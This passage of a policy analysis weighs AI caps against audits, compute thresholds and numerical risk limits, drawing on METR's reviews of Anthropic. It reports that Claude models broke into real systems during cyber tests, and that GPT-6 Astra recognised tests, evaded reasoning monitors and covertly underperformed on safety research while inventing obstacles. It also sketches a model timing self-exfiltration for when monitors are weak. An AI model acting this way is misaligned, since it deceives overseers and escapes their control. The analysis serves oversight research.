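Some invented numbers show how these arguments fit together. A government thinks there is a 0.2 chance that the world is dangerous, meaning that AI will cause a disaster unless someone caps it. The disaster would cause a loss of 100 units. A cap would prevent it but cause a loss of 10. Doing nothing therefore leads to an average loss of 20 (0.2 × 100), so a cap is worth having if the only alternative is to do nothing.

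The government can also run audits first. They cost 1 and reveal whether the world is dangerous. But if it is dangerous, there is a probability *q* that the disaster happens before the audits finish. If it doesn't, the government imposes the cap in time and pays 10. In a safe world the audits are the only cost. On average, waiting costs

1 + 0.2 × [100*q* + 10(1 − *q*)] = 3 + 18*q*.

Capping now costs 10, so waiting is better as long as *q* is below about 0.39, which seems to favor procedures. But if the disaster causes a loss of 1,000, the break-even value of *q* falls to about 0.035. The break-even value is 35 / (loss − 10), so it approaches zero as the loss grows toward human extinction.

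These probabilities are easier to judge as lengths of time. Suppose the audits take a year and that, in a dangerous world, the disaster has the same chance of striking each month until it happens. With a loss of 100, waiting is better if the disaster would take more than about two years to arrive on average. That threshold rises to about 28 years with a loss of 1,000.

So far the audits have been perfect. Suppose instead that they detect only some dangers, that they never raise a false alarm, and that any danger they miss later causes the disaster. With *q* at 0.1 and a loss of 100, waiting costs about 8.0 if audits catch 80% of dangers and about 11.3 if they catch 60%. The break-even rate is about 68%. (These rates are invented as well; what real audits have detected is a separate question.)

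Detecting a danger helps only if the government acts on it. If audits catch 80% of dangers and the government acts on 80% of the warnings, it acts on only 64% of dangers, and the loss from waiting is 10.6. The case for starting with mild rules is therefore weaker when the political system is slow to tighten them.

The need for a register, by contrast, is a reason to audit first. Suppose that a cap without a register prevents only 80% of disasters, because some developers escape notice. The average loss from capping now is then 14, including 4 from the disasters the cap fails to stop. If the audit period also gives the government a complete register, the break-even value of *q* rises to about 0.61.

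| Case (loss of 100 unless stated) | Cap now | Audit first |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect audits, *q* = 0.1 | 10 | 4.8 |
| Perfect audits, *q* = 0.5 | 10 | 12.0 |
| Perfect audits, *q* = 0.1, loss of 1,000 | 10 | 22.8 |
| Audits catch 80%, *q* = 0.1 | 10 | 8.0 |
| Audits catch 60%, *q* = 0.1 | 10 | 11.3 |
| Audits catch 80%, government acts on 80% of warnings, *q* = 0.1 | 10 | 10.6 |
| Perfect audits, *q* = 0.1, cap without a register prevents 80% of disasters | 14 | 4.8 |

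The case for beginning with procedures therefore depends on how fast the danger could arrive, how large the loss would be and how good the audits are. The larger the loss, the better the audits must be. With a loss of 1,000, a government should leave developers uncapped only if it puts the chance of danger below 1%. If its initial estimate is 20%, it needs a clean result from audits that catch about 96% of dangers to bring the estimate that low. With worse audits, it would impose the cap whatever the auditors found, so it would gain nothing by waiting for them.

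### Irreversibility and learning

Economists have studied this kind of choice since the 1970s, at first for wild land. In *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, Arrow and Fisher (1974) considered irreversible development when people may later learn more about what they would lose. Suppose that developing a valley brings 4 now, and later either a gain of 20 or a loss of 20, with equal chances. Developing now is worth 4 on average. Waiting is worth 10 on average, because the owner can find out which outcome is coming and develop only if it is the gain. An owner who ignored the chance to learn would value waiting at nothing and develop now. The OECD defines the "quasi-option value" as the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible commitment, which is 10 in this example.

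Waiting isn't always the right choice. If developing the valley brought 15 now, the owner should go ahead despite the risk. Fisher and Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, defend the concept against critics but agree that immediate development can still be right.

Applying the idea to AI depends on which action is hard to undo. If it is training or releasing a dangerous model, the theory supports starting with a cap or a pause to hold developers back while people learn. If it is the cap, the theory supports starting with audits. The OECD notes that the costs of a policy can be irreversible too. A cap might cause a country to permanently lose its lead in AI, or it might remain in law long after anyone needs it.

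The worked example used the second view, since a government that capped AI at the start lost the full 10 even in a safe world. Suppose instead that the government caps AI only while the audits run and lifts the cap if they find no danger. With perfect audits and *q* at 0.1, this beats auditing without a cap as long as the loss from the temporary cap is less than 2.25 in a safe world. A cap that causes little loss and that the government really can lift may therefore be a better start than audits alone.

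That result depends on the audits revealing just as much under a cap. Fisher and Hanemann distinguish independent learning, where information arrives whether or not anyone develops the land, from dependent learning, where only development produces it. Biologists can study the medicinal uses of a forest's plants without clearing the forest, but an oil company has to drill to find out whether there is enough oil. AI involves both, since researchers can learn a lot from existing models but may have to train a much larger one to find out what it can do. Dependent learning strengthens the case for *some* development. How much development it justifies depends on whether a small step reveals most of what people need to know, as a few exploratory wells might.

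Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, apply similar reasoning to a technology like generative AI that spreads through an economy. It raises growth but may turn out to have disastrous uses, and some industries that adopt it won't be able to switch back. As time passes without a disaster, people become more confident that none is coming, so Acemoglu and Lensman conclude that adoption should start slowly and speed up later. In their numerical example, the initial chance that a disaster will ever happen is 20%, the average wait is 20 years if one is coming, and half of the industries using the technology can't switch back. If the new technology grows by 2.6% a year, against 2% for the old one, full adoption should take about 40 years. If it grows by 3.8%, full adoption should take almost 60 years, because a more capable technology would also do more damage.

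These delays are long partly because people in the model learn slowly, since their only evidence is that no disaster has happened yet. By the model's formula, ten years without a disaster lower the estimate from 20% only to about 13%. A good audit would teach people much more in much less time. Acemoglu and Lensman also assume that society is neutral about risk, that the damage grows in proportion to the technology's capability, and that wider adoption neither speeds up learning nor makes a disaster more likely. They urge caution in interpreting their conclusions. Faster adoption may be right if, for example, regulation can prevent misuse.

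Their policies also come in a different order from Amodei's. One option is to bar the technology from the most dangerous industries until the risk of disaster has fallen far enough, and let other industries use it freely. The strictest rule comes first, and the government later removes it.

*Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) allows for both kinds of learning. In its model, a developer decides how far to scale up a technology and can't scale it back down. The developer knows at least as much as the regulator, but it gains more than society does from success or suffers less from failure. The solution is a cap on the technology's scale in each period, which the regulator adjusts as evidence comes in. The regulator sets the cap at the level it would choose if it ran the technology itself, and the developer decides how far to scale up within that limit.

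A developer that stays below the cap does so because it knows something discouraging or sees value in waiting. Society has at least as much reason for caution, so it benefits too. Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that no other policy has a better worst-case result than the cap across everything the developer might know and all the preferences covered by their proof. Among the policies with this guarantee, the cap is the only one the regulator would have no reason to abandon later.

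An adaptive cap of this kind applies from the first day, although it may be too loose at first to restrict anyone. Procedures and limits then operate together, and the limit's tightness depends on the evidence. The proof assumes perfect enforcement, so in practice a regulator would still need developers to report their activities. Koh and Sanguanmoo leave open how to monitor and enforce the cap, and who should set it.

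They also think the 2023 open letter asking for a pause was premature in hindsight, since more powerful systems had not caused significant harm and building them had taught people a great deal. What people learned by building them is a real example of dependent learning. The absence of significant harm is weaker evidence than it sounds, because several years without a disaster are likely even in a dangerous world. By Acemoglu and Lensman's formula, three such years would lower an estimate of 20% only to about 18%.

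## What do registration and audits tell a regulator?

An authority can use a register to learn who is training large models, where, and with how much computing power, but it learns very little about what the models will do. Auditors are supposed to find that out. The best evidence of how well they can do this comes from METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that tests frontier models and published several reviews of Anthropic in 2026.

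### What developers file

President Biden's executive order of October 2023, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, shows what a register might contain. It required developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP to describe their training plans, state who held the models' weights and how the weights were protected, and submit the results of tests in which people tried to make the models misbehave. It also required owners of very large computing clusters to report each cluster's location and total computing power.

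The timing of a filing affects its use. If developers file before training, officials have time to ask questions, send auditors or, where the law allows it, object. But the filing then describes a plan, and a developer may decide halfway through to train for longer. If developers file after training, the figures are exact and test results are available, but someone could already have stolen the model. The EU's AI Act requires a developer to notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or knowing that it will. Aguirre's quarterly reports would give the authority a running total.

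Registration helps officials choose whom to inspect and find the right people quickly after an incident. It also lets them punish developers for false filings, and it is much easier to prove in court that a developer filed a false number than that its model was unsafe. Registration alone doesn't give officials the power to refuse permission.

### Counting the operations

If a compute threshold decides who must register, developers need to estimate their compute before they start. The usual estimate is

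training FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens.

Parameters are the model's weights, and tokens are the fragments of words that the model reads. Making a prediction takes about two operations per parameter for each token, a multiplication and an addition. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more.

Suppose Northmere plans a model with 400 billion active parameters and 40 trillion training tokens. ("Active" parameters are those the model uses for any one token. Many large models use only a fraction of their parameters at a time.) The estimate is

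6 × (4 × 10¹¹) × (4 × 10¹³) = 9.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

This is 4% below a threshold of 10²⁶, so Northmere doesn't have to register. Another 1.7 trillion tokens would put it over.

With a margin this small, the counting method can determine whether a model crosses the threshold. The formula ignores the operations a model uses to compare each token with the others in the same passage. For a model with 100 layers, each 16,000 numbers wide, that reads 8,000 tokens at a time, these operations add about 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, bringing the total to 1.02 × 10²⁶, above the threshold. But each token only needs to be compared with earlier ones, and a developer that counts only those comparisons adds half as much, for a total of 9.9 × 10²⁵, below the threshold. Both methods are defensible, so a law with a compute threshold should specify one.

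An authority with a register of clusters can check such figures against the hardware. An H100 chip performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second at full speed, and perhaps 40% of that in a real training run. At that rate, 100,000 chips would finish Northmere's run in about 28 days. If the cluster was busy for 90 days, it could have performed about 3.1 × 10²⁶ operations, over three times what Northmere declared. The company may have been running failed experiments or serving customers, but officials would know to ask how it used the extra computing time.

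### What the count leaves out

Developers now do much of a model's training after the initial training on text. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts problems and training strengthens whatever led to success. Producing an attempt takes about two operations per parameter for each token, and learning from it takes six. If Northmere's model produces and learns from 5 trillion tokens, this stage uses another 1.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which brings the total to 1.12 × 10²⁶. Whether Northmere must register then depends on whether the law counts this stage, as California's SB 53 does.

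The computing a model does when it is used is harder to include, because nobody knows the amount in advance. When a model writes a million tokens of reasoning about a problem, it uses about a thousand times as much computing as when it writes a thousand, and it may solve problems that it would otherwise fail. Its training total is the same either way. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the forecaster Peter Wildeford, who estimates that AI companies use something like 10,000 times as much compute with their own models as outsiders can. The most capable version of a model may therefore be one that only its developer can afford to run.

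In distillation, a small model learns from a large one's answers. Training a model with 50 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens of these answers takes 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, or 3% of the threshold, though the model may inherit much of the larger one's ability. Fine-tuning, or training a finished model further, raises the question of who should register. Suppose Northmere publishes its model's weights and another company uses almost no compute to make the model good at hacking. Under European Commission guidance, that company counts as the developer of a new model only if it uses more than a third of the original compute, or 3.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP in this case.

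These gaps are less serious if the threshold is the initial filter that Heim and Koessler describe. Such a filter has to be easy to apply early, and compute is one of the few things a developer can estimate before a model exists. Officials can correct some of the filter's mistakes. The European Commission, for example, may designate a model below its threshold for other reasons, such as its capabilities or number of users. But officials have to know about the model first, and a developer below the threshold has no duty to draw their attention to it.

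### Regulating the firm

Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan (2025) propose a different trigger for regulation in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, a paper for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. Duties would apply to companies that are large enough as developers, for instance those that spend $1 billion a year on AI research and development. The law would then cover everything such a company does with its models, including how it protects them from theft and uses them internally.

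This avoids most of the counting problems, because Northmere's accounts include the main training run, reinforcement learning and distillation, whichever of them produced its capabilities. It also suits risks that arise before release. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), METR studied the risk from AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI were using inside their own companies. A rule that applies at release would miss those agents.

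The main drawback of a spending rule is that it can miss a small company that makes a dangerous model, especially by fine-tuning or distilling someone else's. The rule also covers a large company whose models are all harmless, and lawyers may try to split a developer into subsidiaries that each spend less than the limit.

Northmere could fall below both the $1 billion spending threshold and the 10²⁶ FLOP compute threshold. At $2 per chip-hour, its training run costs about $130 million, so its spending stays under $1 billion unless the rest of its research is expensive. Anthropic's June 2026 framework would cover Northmere, because the framework's compute threshold is lower and Northmere has enough revenue to meet its company-size test. A test that combines compute and company size can exempt small companies without letting a large one avoid the rule by training on slightly fewer tokens, but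 only if legislators set the compute threshold well below what frontier models use.

### How much an auditor can see

What an audit can establish depends mostly on the auditor's access.

| Access | What the auditor can establish | What the auditor may miss |
|---|---|---|
| Public documents | Whether the developer's argument is consistent and its conclusions follow from the evidence it cites | Evidence the developer left out |
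| A test interface | That the model can do at least certain things | Abilities the tests failed to bring out, and anything about how the company works |
| Internal evidence, such as private reports and logs | Whether public statements match what the company knows, and how models behave in real use | Anything the company did not think to provide |
| Embedded, with access like an employee's | How the company trains and monitors its models, and what its staff believe | Deliberate concealment, and whatever a small team has no time to examine |

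In March 2026, METR reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, using public documents, its own tests of the model and nonpublic material from the company (METR, 2026). Its tests measured, among other things, the model's "time horizon", which is how long a task can be, judged by the time a human expert would need, before the model usually fails.

Gathering internal evidence for an auditor can reveal problems before the auditor reads any of it. In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed three cases in which Claude models had broken into other organisations' real systems during cybersecurity tests. The models had been told that they were in a simulation, but someone had misconfigured it and left it connected to the internet. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that Anthropic found these cases by searching about 141,000 transcripts. While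 assembling transcripts for METR in August, the company found a set that the search had missed, which contained a fourth break-in. It then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious.

Embedded access is the newest level. Amodei had promised it in September, and on 15 October Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that METR had started to receive it. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the six employees got company equipment, workspace and the use of internal tools. Anthropic says it lets evaluators see the evidence about safety and publish their conclusions because some of that evidence would help criminals or competitors if the company published it.

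### METR's reviews of Anthropic

In May 2026, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's argument that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. Anthropic relied partly on an internal survey about the use of its models. METR thought the sample was too small and the questions too coarse, and noticed that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR would probably have rejected the conclusion on Anthropic's evidence alone. It accepted the conclusion because its own tests had since shown that the model couldn't do research in key fields, and because nobody had publicly reported the model automating any of those fields.

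The October review covered the harder question of whether Anthropic's models might cause a catastrophe because they are misaligned, meaning that they pursue goals their developer didn't intend. For *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from the company's internal version of its August report, and they describe their review as relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or redacted any part but did neither, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions at its request.

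Their best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk low as of July 2026. They based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities and less on the company's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that their own methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

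Misalignment is hard to rule out partly because different reasons for doubting it may share the same weakness. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) gives four reasons to think that severe, pervasive and undetected misalignment is very unlikely: experience with earlier models, experiments with training designed to produce bad behaviour, the training these models received, and tests of their alignment. Each reason alone supports only "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely". If each one cut the odds to a third and all four were independent, together they would cut the odds by a factor of 81. But if all four had the same blind spot, such as models that behave well whenever they suspect a test, together they might cut the odds only to a third. A reader therefore needs to know how far the reasons overlap to judge the strength of the whole argument.

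METR had much better access when it assessed how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. They held about fifteen interviews and examined data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) on 5 November.

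METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised if the, true figure were near 1.3 or 3 times as fast. Its main measurement was an index combining many benchmark scores, on which Anthropic's scores had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable analyses of the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gave 1.4. METR guessed that AI was responsible for most of the acceleration, perhaps 80%.

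Readers can't check much of METR's review, because Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR was free to state its overall conclusions about risk, and to disclose that Anthropic had redacted evidence and whether its findings depended on that evidence. But the redactions included the analysis of bottlenecks, as Mowshowitz notes, and bottlenecks largely determine whether progress will keep speeding up. METR's lightweight review in October had no redactions, but this one was its most thorough. When auditors get more useful access, a larger share of what they find will probably be secret.

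Even so, the deeper access revealed an estimate that the public documents had hidden. In August, Anthropic had said publicly that AI was speeding up its research considerably, but by less than a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version, in which the company's central estimate was just below two and it considered a figure above two "plausible". METR calculated a speedup of 1.97 from one of the company's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. The public wording was literally accurate, but it would have misled a regulator who had only the public version.

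The difference mattered because Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for dramatic acceleration. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the models of mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Anthropic stated in an amended securities filing on 10 November that it had met the threshold. It based this conclusion on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed in current ones.

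### Who chooses the auditor

METR depends on Anthropic for its access, and *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) concludes that it is not. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that its building also hosts some of them. Gyges argues that an accountant with such ties would have to withdraw from an audit. METR refuses money from AI companies but accepts free use of their models, which are their main product. According to Gyges, some of its funding originates with a foundation whose main donors have invested in Anthropic. METR has about 35 employees, compared with thousands at Anthropic, and the November assessment took a little over half a person-year of work.

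There is good evidence from outside AI that an auditor's incentives affect its findings. In the Indian state of Gujarat, industrial plants used to choose and pay the auditors who measured their pollution. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes an experiment that changed this for some plants. Their auditors were assigned at random, received a fixed fee from a central fund and faced random checks on their readings. These auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant met the pollution standard, and the plants then polluted less.

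METR's record doesn't look like that of the old auditors in Gujarat. It has said publicly that Anthropic's evidence was inadequate, that its monitoring seemed weaker than advertised, and that the company might have crossed a safety threshold without announcing it. Boero (2026) reports in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* that, under terms announced in October, Anthropic can no longer veto what METR publishes, although it can still require some redactions. METR's staff also have a reputation to protect, and because METR takes no fee, it can withdraw more easily.

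Gyges puts less weight on the objection that Anthropic can end the arrangement whenever it likes, but for a regulator this may be the most important one. A company can deal with complaints about social ties by inviting other evaluators, and Anthropic already works with the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture. But as long as access is voluntary, the companies with the most to hide can refuse it, and a company that accepts an auditor can remove it later, when its circumstances worsen. The remedy is much the same as in Gujarat. A public authority assigns the auditors, pays them from a levy on developers and has others repeat a sample of their work, while the law guarantees them access. This would also reduce the secrecy, because officials with a legal right to see the evidence could read what Anthropic redacted. Mowshowitz wants Congress to subpoena the full assessment.

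An authority would still have to find qualified auditors, and many people who understand frontier models well enough to audit them have worked at the companies or have friends there. A strict rule on social ties might exclude most of the competent auditors for several years.

### Auditing without a standard

Financial auditors compare a company's accounts with accounting rules. Nobody has written comparable rules for showing that an AI model won't escape its developer's control. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, an essay written in a personal capacity, Cotra (2026), who works at METR, calls talk of "verifying" and "auditing" premature. No settled methods exist for measuring whether a model might try to undermine human control, and a developer may have trained its models to do well on the existing tests. Companies' safety claims are also too vague for anyone to verify or disprove.

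Cotra would therefore have outside evaluators work more like scientists, forming hypotheses about the risks, looking for evidence and publishing as much of it as possible. Publication would let companies copy each other's safety methods, which competitors find hard to share privately. It would also help outsiders tell which evaluators are competent and which are too friendly to the companies. Independent scientists, who have less to gain than company employees from moving quickly, could help write the standards. On this view, METR's reviews are early research into what an audit should contain, and it would be a mistake to treat them as certificates.

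The November assessment shows how hard this is to achieve. Cotra wants readers to be able to form their own view from the published evidence, but most of the best evidence is redacted. Readers mostly have to trust METR's judgement, a situation the essay had warned against six weeks earlier.

An authority could already write standards for the parts of an audit that don't depend on further scientific progress. An auditor can check whether a test environment is connected to the internet, and that check would have prevented all four of Anthropic's break-ins. An auditor can also check whether a company counted its survey responses correctly, whether its monitors cover every internal agent, and whether its public and private estimates agree. These checks would not establish that a model is safe, but they would catch many of the failures that companies have had.

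Access doesn't make up for missing standards. Irene Solaiman, policy chief of Hugging Face, argued that evaluators also need expertise and tests that others can repeat, EconoTimes reports. Hugging Face hosts AI models and has discussed becoming an evaluator for Anthropic.

### Models that hold back

Unlike a car's brakes, an AI model may behave differently when it is being tested. The AI news site Transformer reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra mentioned being tested much more often in its written reasoning than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra also writes down less of its reasoning, so it may recognize tests even more often than this suggests. Apollo Research, which tested Astra before its release, concluded that this made its test results less useful. If a model knows it is being tested and behaves well, the tester can't tell how it would behave otherwise.

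Reading a model's reasoning can reveal things its behaviour doesn't, but this method has also become less reliable. OpenAI found that, under adversarial conditions, Astra-class models could evade the monitors that read their reasoning. It says most of this evidence comes from tests in which it told the models to evade monitoring. It also reports that Astra was less likely than Sol to break safety and security restrictions overall, but this is only partly reassuring because the comparison comes from evaluations, and Astra often recognises when it is being evaluated.

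*Covert underperformance on safety research tasks*, published by OpenAI in November 2026, describes a model, Astra, that did worse work without saying so. Staff had seen Astra abandon working solutions and invent obstacles while helping with safety research. To measure this, OpenAI gave it matched coding tasks, presented either as safety research or as research to make AI more capable. Astra completed about 10% of the graded items in the safety version and about 16% in the other, while another model, Sol, showed essentially no gap. The drop was associated with ethical doubts about the work, and OpenAI thinks that openly refusing would arguably have been right for many of the tasks, such as teaching a model to evade monitors. The gap grew during reinforcement learning, but OpenAI didn't find the exact cause, and its monitors mostly missed the behaviour.

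The experiment shows that a low score can reflect unwillingness as well as inability. It doesn't show that Astra would hide a talent for making weapons, because the tasks were research assistance, not tests of dangerous abilities. Still, this ambiguity is a problem for any safety argument based on what a model can't do, and METR relied mainly on such an argument when it accepted Anthropic's conclusion in October. Anthropic's own report lists stronger hidden capabilities and more awareness of being tested among the ways its assessment could be wrong.

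OpenAI did find the gap, however, and an outside auditor could use the same method, which is to change a task's description while keeping the work identical. The auditor would need about 490 independent items in each version to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between 10% and 16%. The auditor would also have to guess which description matters. OpenAI had a clue because its staff had watched the model at work, but an auditor with only a test interface might have compared the wrong descriptions.

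With deeper access to the company's systems, an auditor can briefly train the model on the task being tested, which rewards it for using abilities it had been holding back. The auditor can also rely less on tests and examine records of ordinary use, where the model has fewer signs that it is being tested. A test interface alone allows neither method, so the case for relying on one weakens as models hold back more during tests.

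### What a hard bound would need

Registration gives a regulator much of what it needs to enforce a compute cap, provided that the law specifies what to count and the regulator can check filings against a register of clusters. The same filings would not be enough to enforce a limit on risk. METR's reviews describe risks as "low" or "very low", which an official can't compare with a maximum probability.

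The invented country audits AI first and caps it only if it finds a danger. With a potential loss of 100, waiting to cap AI made sense only if audits caught at least about 68% of dangers. Nobody knows the real rate. Anthropic's first search found three of its four known break-ins, or 75%, but with only four cases the true rate could be anywhere from about 20% to 99%. A break-in also leaves records that investigators can search, while a hidden goal may not. METR doubts that its methods would detect a higher risk, which is a reason not to assume that audits catch most misalignment.

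Suppose instead that a law imposed a waiting period on any company whose progress had reached twice its earlier rate. Because METR's confidence interval runs from 1.5 to 2.8, the authority could not prove that Anthropic was above the limit, and Anthropic could not prove that it was below. Until measurements improve, the outcome would depend on which side has the burden of proof, so legislators would have to decide that before choosing the number.

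Requiring developers to prove safety makes imperfect audits much more useful, because auditors can already find that a company has not shown its model to be safe. It also leads to mistaken refusals. Under such a rule, an authority that read only Anthropic's evidence on Opus 4.6 and automated research would probably have blocked the model, although METR considered the risk very low. That mistake would have been fairly easy to correct, since METR's own test results could have supplied the missing evidence and Anthropic could have applied again.

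## Can a numerical risk limit be set and checked?

AI companies and METR mostly describe risk in words. In early 2026, Anthropic rated the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 as "very low but not negligible", and METR agreed. By August, Anthropic had raised its rating for misalignment risk from "very low" to "low", according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blogger's guide to the company's second risk report. These labels don't show whether the risk had doubled or grown a hundredfold. Other companies are no clearer. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) graded 12 companies' safety policies against practices from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and all 12 scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would accept.

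### What a limit has to specify

For officials to apply a risk limit, it must specify a harm, a maximum probability, a period and a burden of proof. Suppose a law lets a company release a model only if it shows that the model has less than a 1 in 10,000 chance per year of causing an incident that kills more than 50 people. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act already define catastrophic risk in similar terms, as death or serious injury to more than 50 people or more than $1 billion in damage (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, 2026), but neither law sets a maximum probability.

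A limit's effect also depends on what it applies to. If 100 developers each release one model that just meets Northmere's limit, the chance that at least one causes a disaster is about 1% a year. Many companies count only "marginal" risk, the amount a model adds to some baseline, and *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) describes how their baselines differ. Some compare themselves with competitors, reasoning that weakening a safeguard adds little risk if a rival's safeguards are already weak. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, from the research organisation GovAI, explains how this can raise total risk, for example when a company misjudges its rival.

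When estimates are too uncertain to show whether a company complies, the outcome depends on who has the burden of proof, as it does with a limit on the pace of progress. A limit must also specify whether the probability includes deliberate attacks, which the Future of Life Institute's 2023 policy does include. Counting attacks makes a limit much stricter, because a safeguard that hardly ever fails by chance may fail every time for someone who has found a way around it.

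### How aviation and nuclear power got their numbers

Aviation's limit of one in a billion per flight-hour came from the accident record. Airliners were having about one serious accident per million flight-hours, and failures of the aircraft's own systems caused roughly a tenth of these. Regulators assumed that an aircraft has about 100 ways to fail catastrophically and divided the risk among them, which gives 10⁻⁶ × 0.1 ÷ 100 = 10⁻⁹.

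Engineers calculate this figure from the failure rates of the parts rather than flying a new aircraft for a billion hours to check it. If an aircraft has three independent hydraulic systems, needs only one, and each has a one in a thousand chance of failing in a given hour, the chance of losing all three in that hour is one in a billion. The result depends heavily on the systems being independent. If a single fault with a one in a million chance of occurring in that hour can disable all three, the chance of losing them all is about a thousand times higher than calculated.

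Software doesn't wear out, so the aviation industry controls it through the DO-178 standard, which requires developers to trace and test every requirement. *Bounding the Black Box* (Levy and Perl, 2026) reports that nobody has attributed a commercial aircraft crash to a failure in software certified under the standard. However, in the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019, flight-control software did what its specification required, and the specification was dangerous. Certification works best when engineers can write down correct behaviour in advance.

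The landmark risk assessment in nuclear power was the Reactor Safety Study of 1975, which *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) describes as the first large-scale use of fault trees and event trees. A fault tree starts from a disaster and works backwards through the combinations of failures that could cause it. An event tree starts from an initial fault, such as a loss of coolant, and works forwards through the success or failure of each safety system. The study estimated the chance of a core melting at about 1 in 20,000 per reactor per year. In 1978, expert reviewers supported the method but concluded that the study had greatly understated its uncertainty.

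The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission adopted numerical safety goals only in 1986. A plant should raise its neighbours' existing risks of accidental death and of death from cancer by no more than 0.1% each. The commission uses these goals to guide its rules, and doesn't require each plant to prove that it meets them. The estimates can also be checked against experience. Commercial reactors have run for roughly 20,000 reactor-years, and five reactors, at Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima, have suffered severe core damage. That is about one per 4,000 reactor-years, although the count includes designs the 1975 study didn't cover.

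### Why testing is not enough

AI has no comparable accident record, so a developer might try to measure the failure rate directly. If a system fails each trial with probability *p*, the chance that it gets through *n* independent trials without a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. This falls to 5% when *n* is about 3/*p*. After *n* trials with no failures, one can therefore be 95% confident that the failure rate is below 3/*n*, a result statisticians call the rule of three.

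| Failure rate to rule out | Trials needed, no failures | Trials needed, one failure |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 | 470 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 47,000 |
| 1 in a million | 3 million | 4.7 million |
| 1 in a billion | 3 billion | 4.7 billion |

A developer can feasibly run three million trials if each is a short answer to a question. But if each trial is a task that takes an AI agent a day, 3,000 copies working in parallel would need almost three years. One in a million is also not an especially strict limit, because a service that answers a billion requests a day would still fail a thousand times a day.

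The trials also have to be independent and resemble real use. If Northmere writes 3,000 questions and has a program rephrase each one a thousand times, it has far fewer than three million independent trials. It still needs to include the rephrased versions, because wording can change how a model responds. Levy and Perl cite research in which small changes to a prompt's form made leading models switch between refusing and complying with harmful requests 5 to 20% of the time. Users also search for phrasing that works and share it, so a failure that occurs once in a million random tests can become routine. Some models also recognise tests, so their behaviour in trials may differ from their behaviour in real use.

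Levy and Perl propose a method that needs fewer trials. An authority sets an acceptable failure probability and a range of inputs. A statistical tool called RoMA then makes small random changes to an input and records how confident the network is in its most plausible wrong answer. It fits a bell curve to these scores, after transforming them if necessary, and uses the curve to calculate how often the network would choose a wrong answer. On networks of about 300 neurons, for which researchers could calculate the exact value, RoMA's estimates were within 1% of it.

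But the result for rare failures depends on the far end of the curve, where RoMA has little or no data. Levy and Perl acknowledge that the scores don't always fit a bell curve, and they leave out deliberate attacks. Their case study is an automatic braking system, whose failures engineers can define in advance. It is harder to see how the method would measure the chance that a chatbot helps someone make a weapon.

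### Building an estimate from parts

A fault tree can estimate a probability that is too small to measure by testing. Suppose Northmere wants to know the chance that its model copies itself to an outside computer within a year. The model has to try (10%), the monitors have to miss the attempt (5%) and the network controls have to fail (2%). Multiplying these invented figures gives 1 in 10,000. But unlike a hydraulic pump, which doesn't choose when to fail, a model that can plan could wait until the monitors and controls are both weak. If waiting raises the last two figures to 50% and 20%, the answer becomes 1 in 100.

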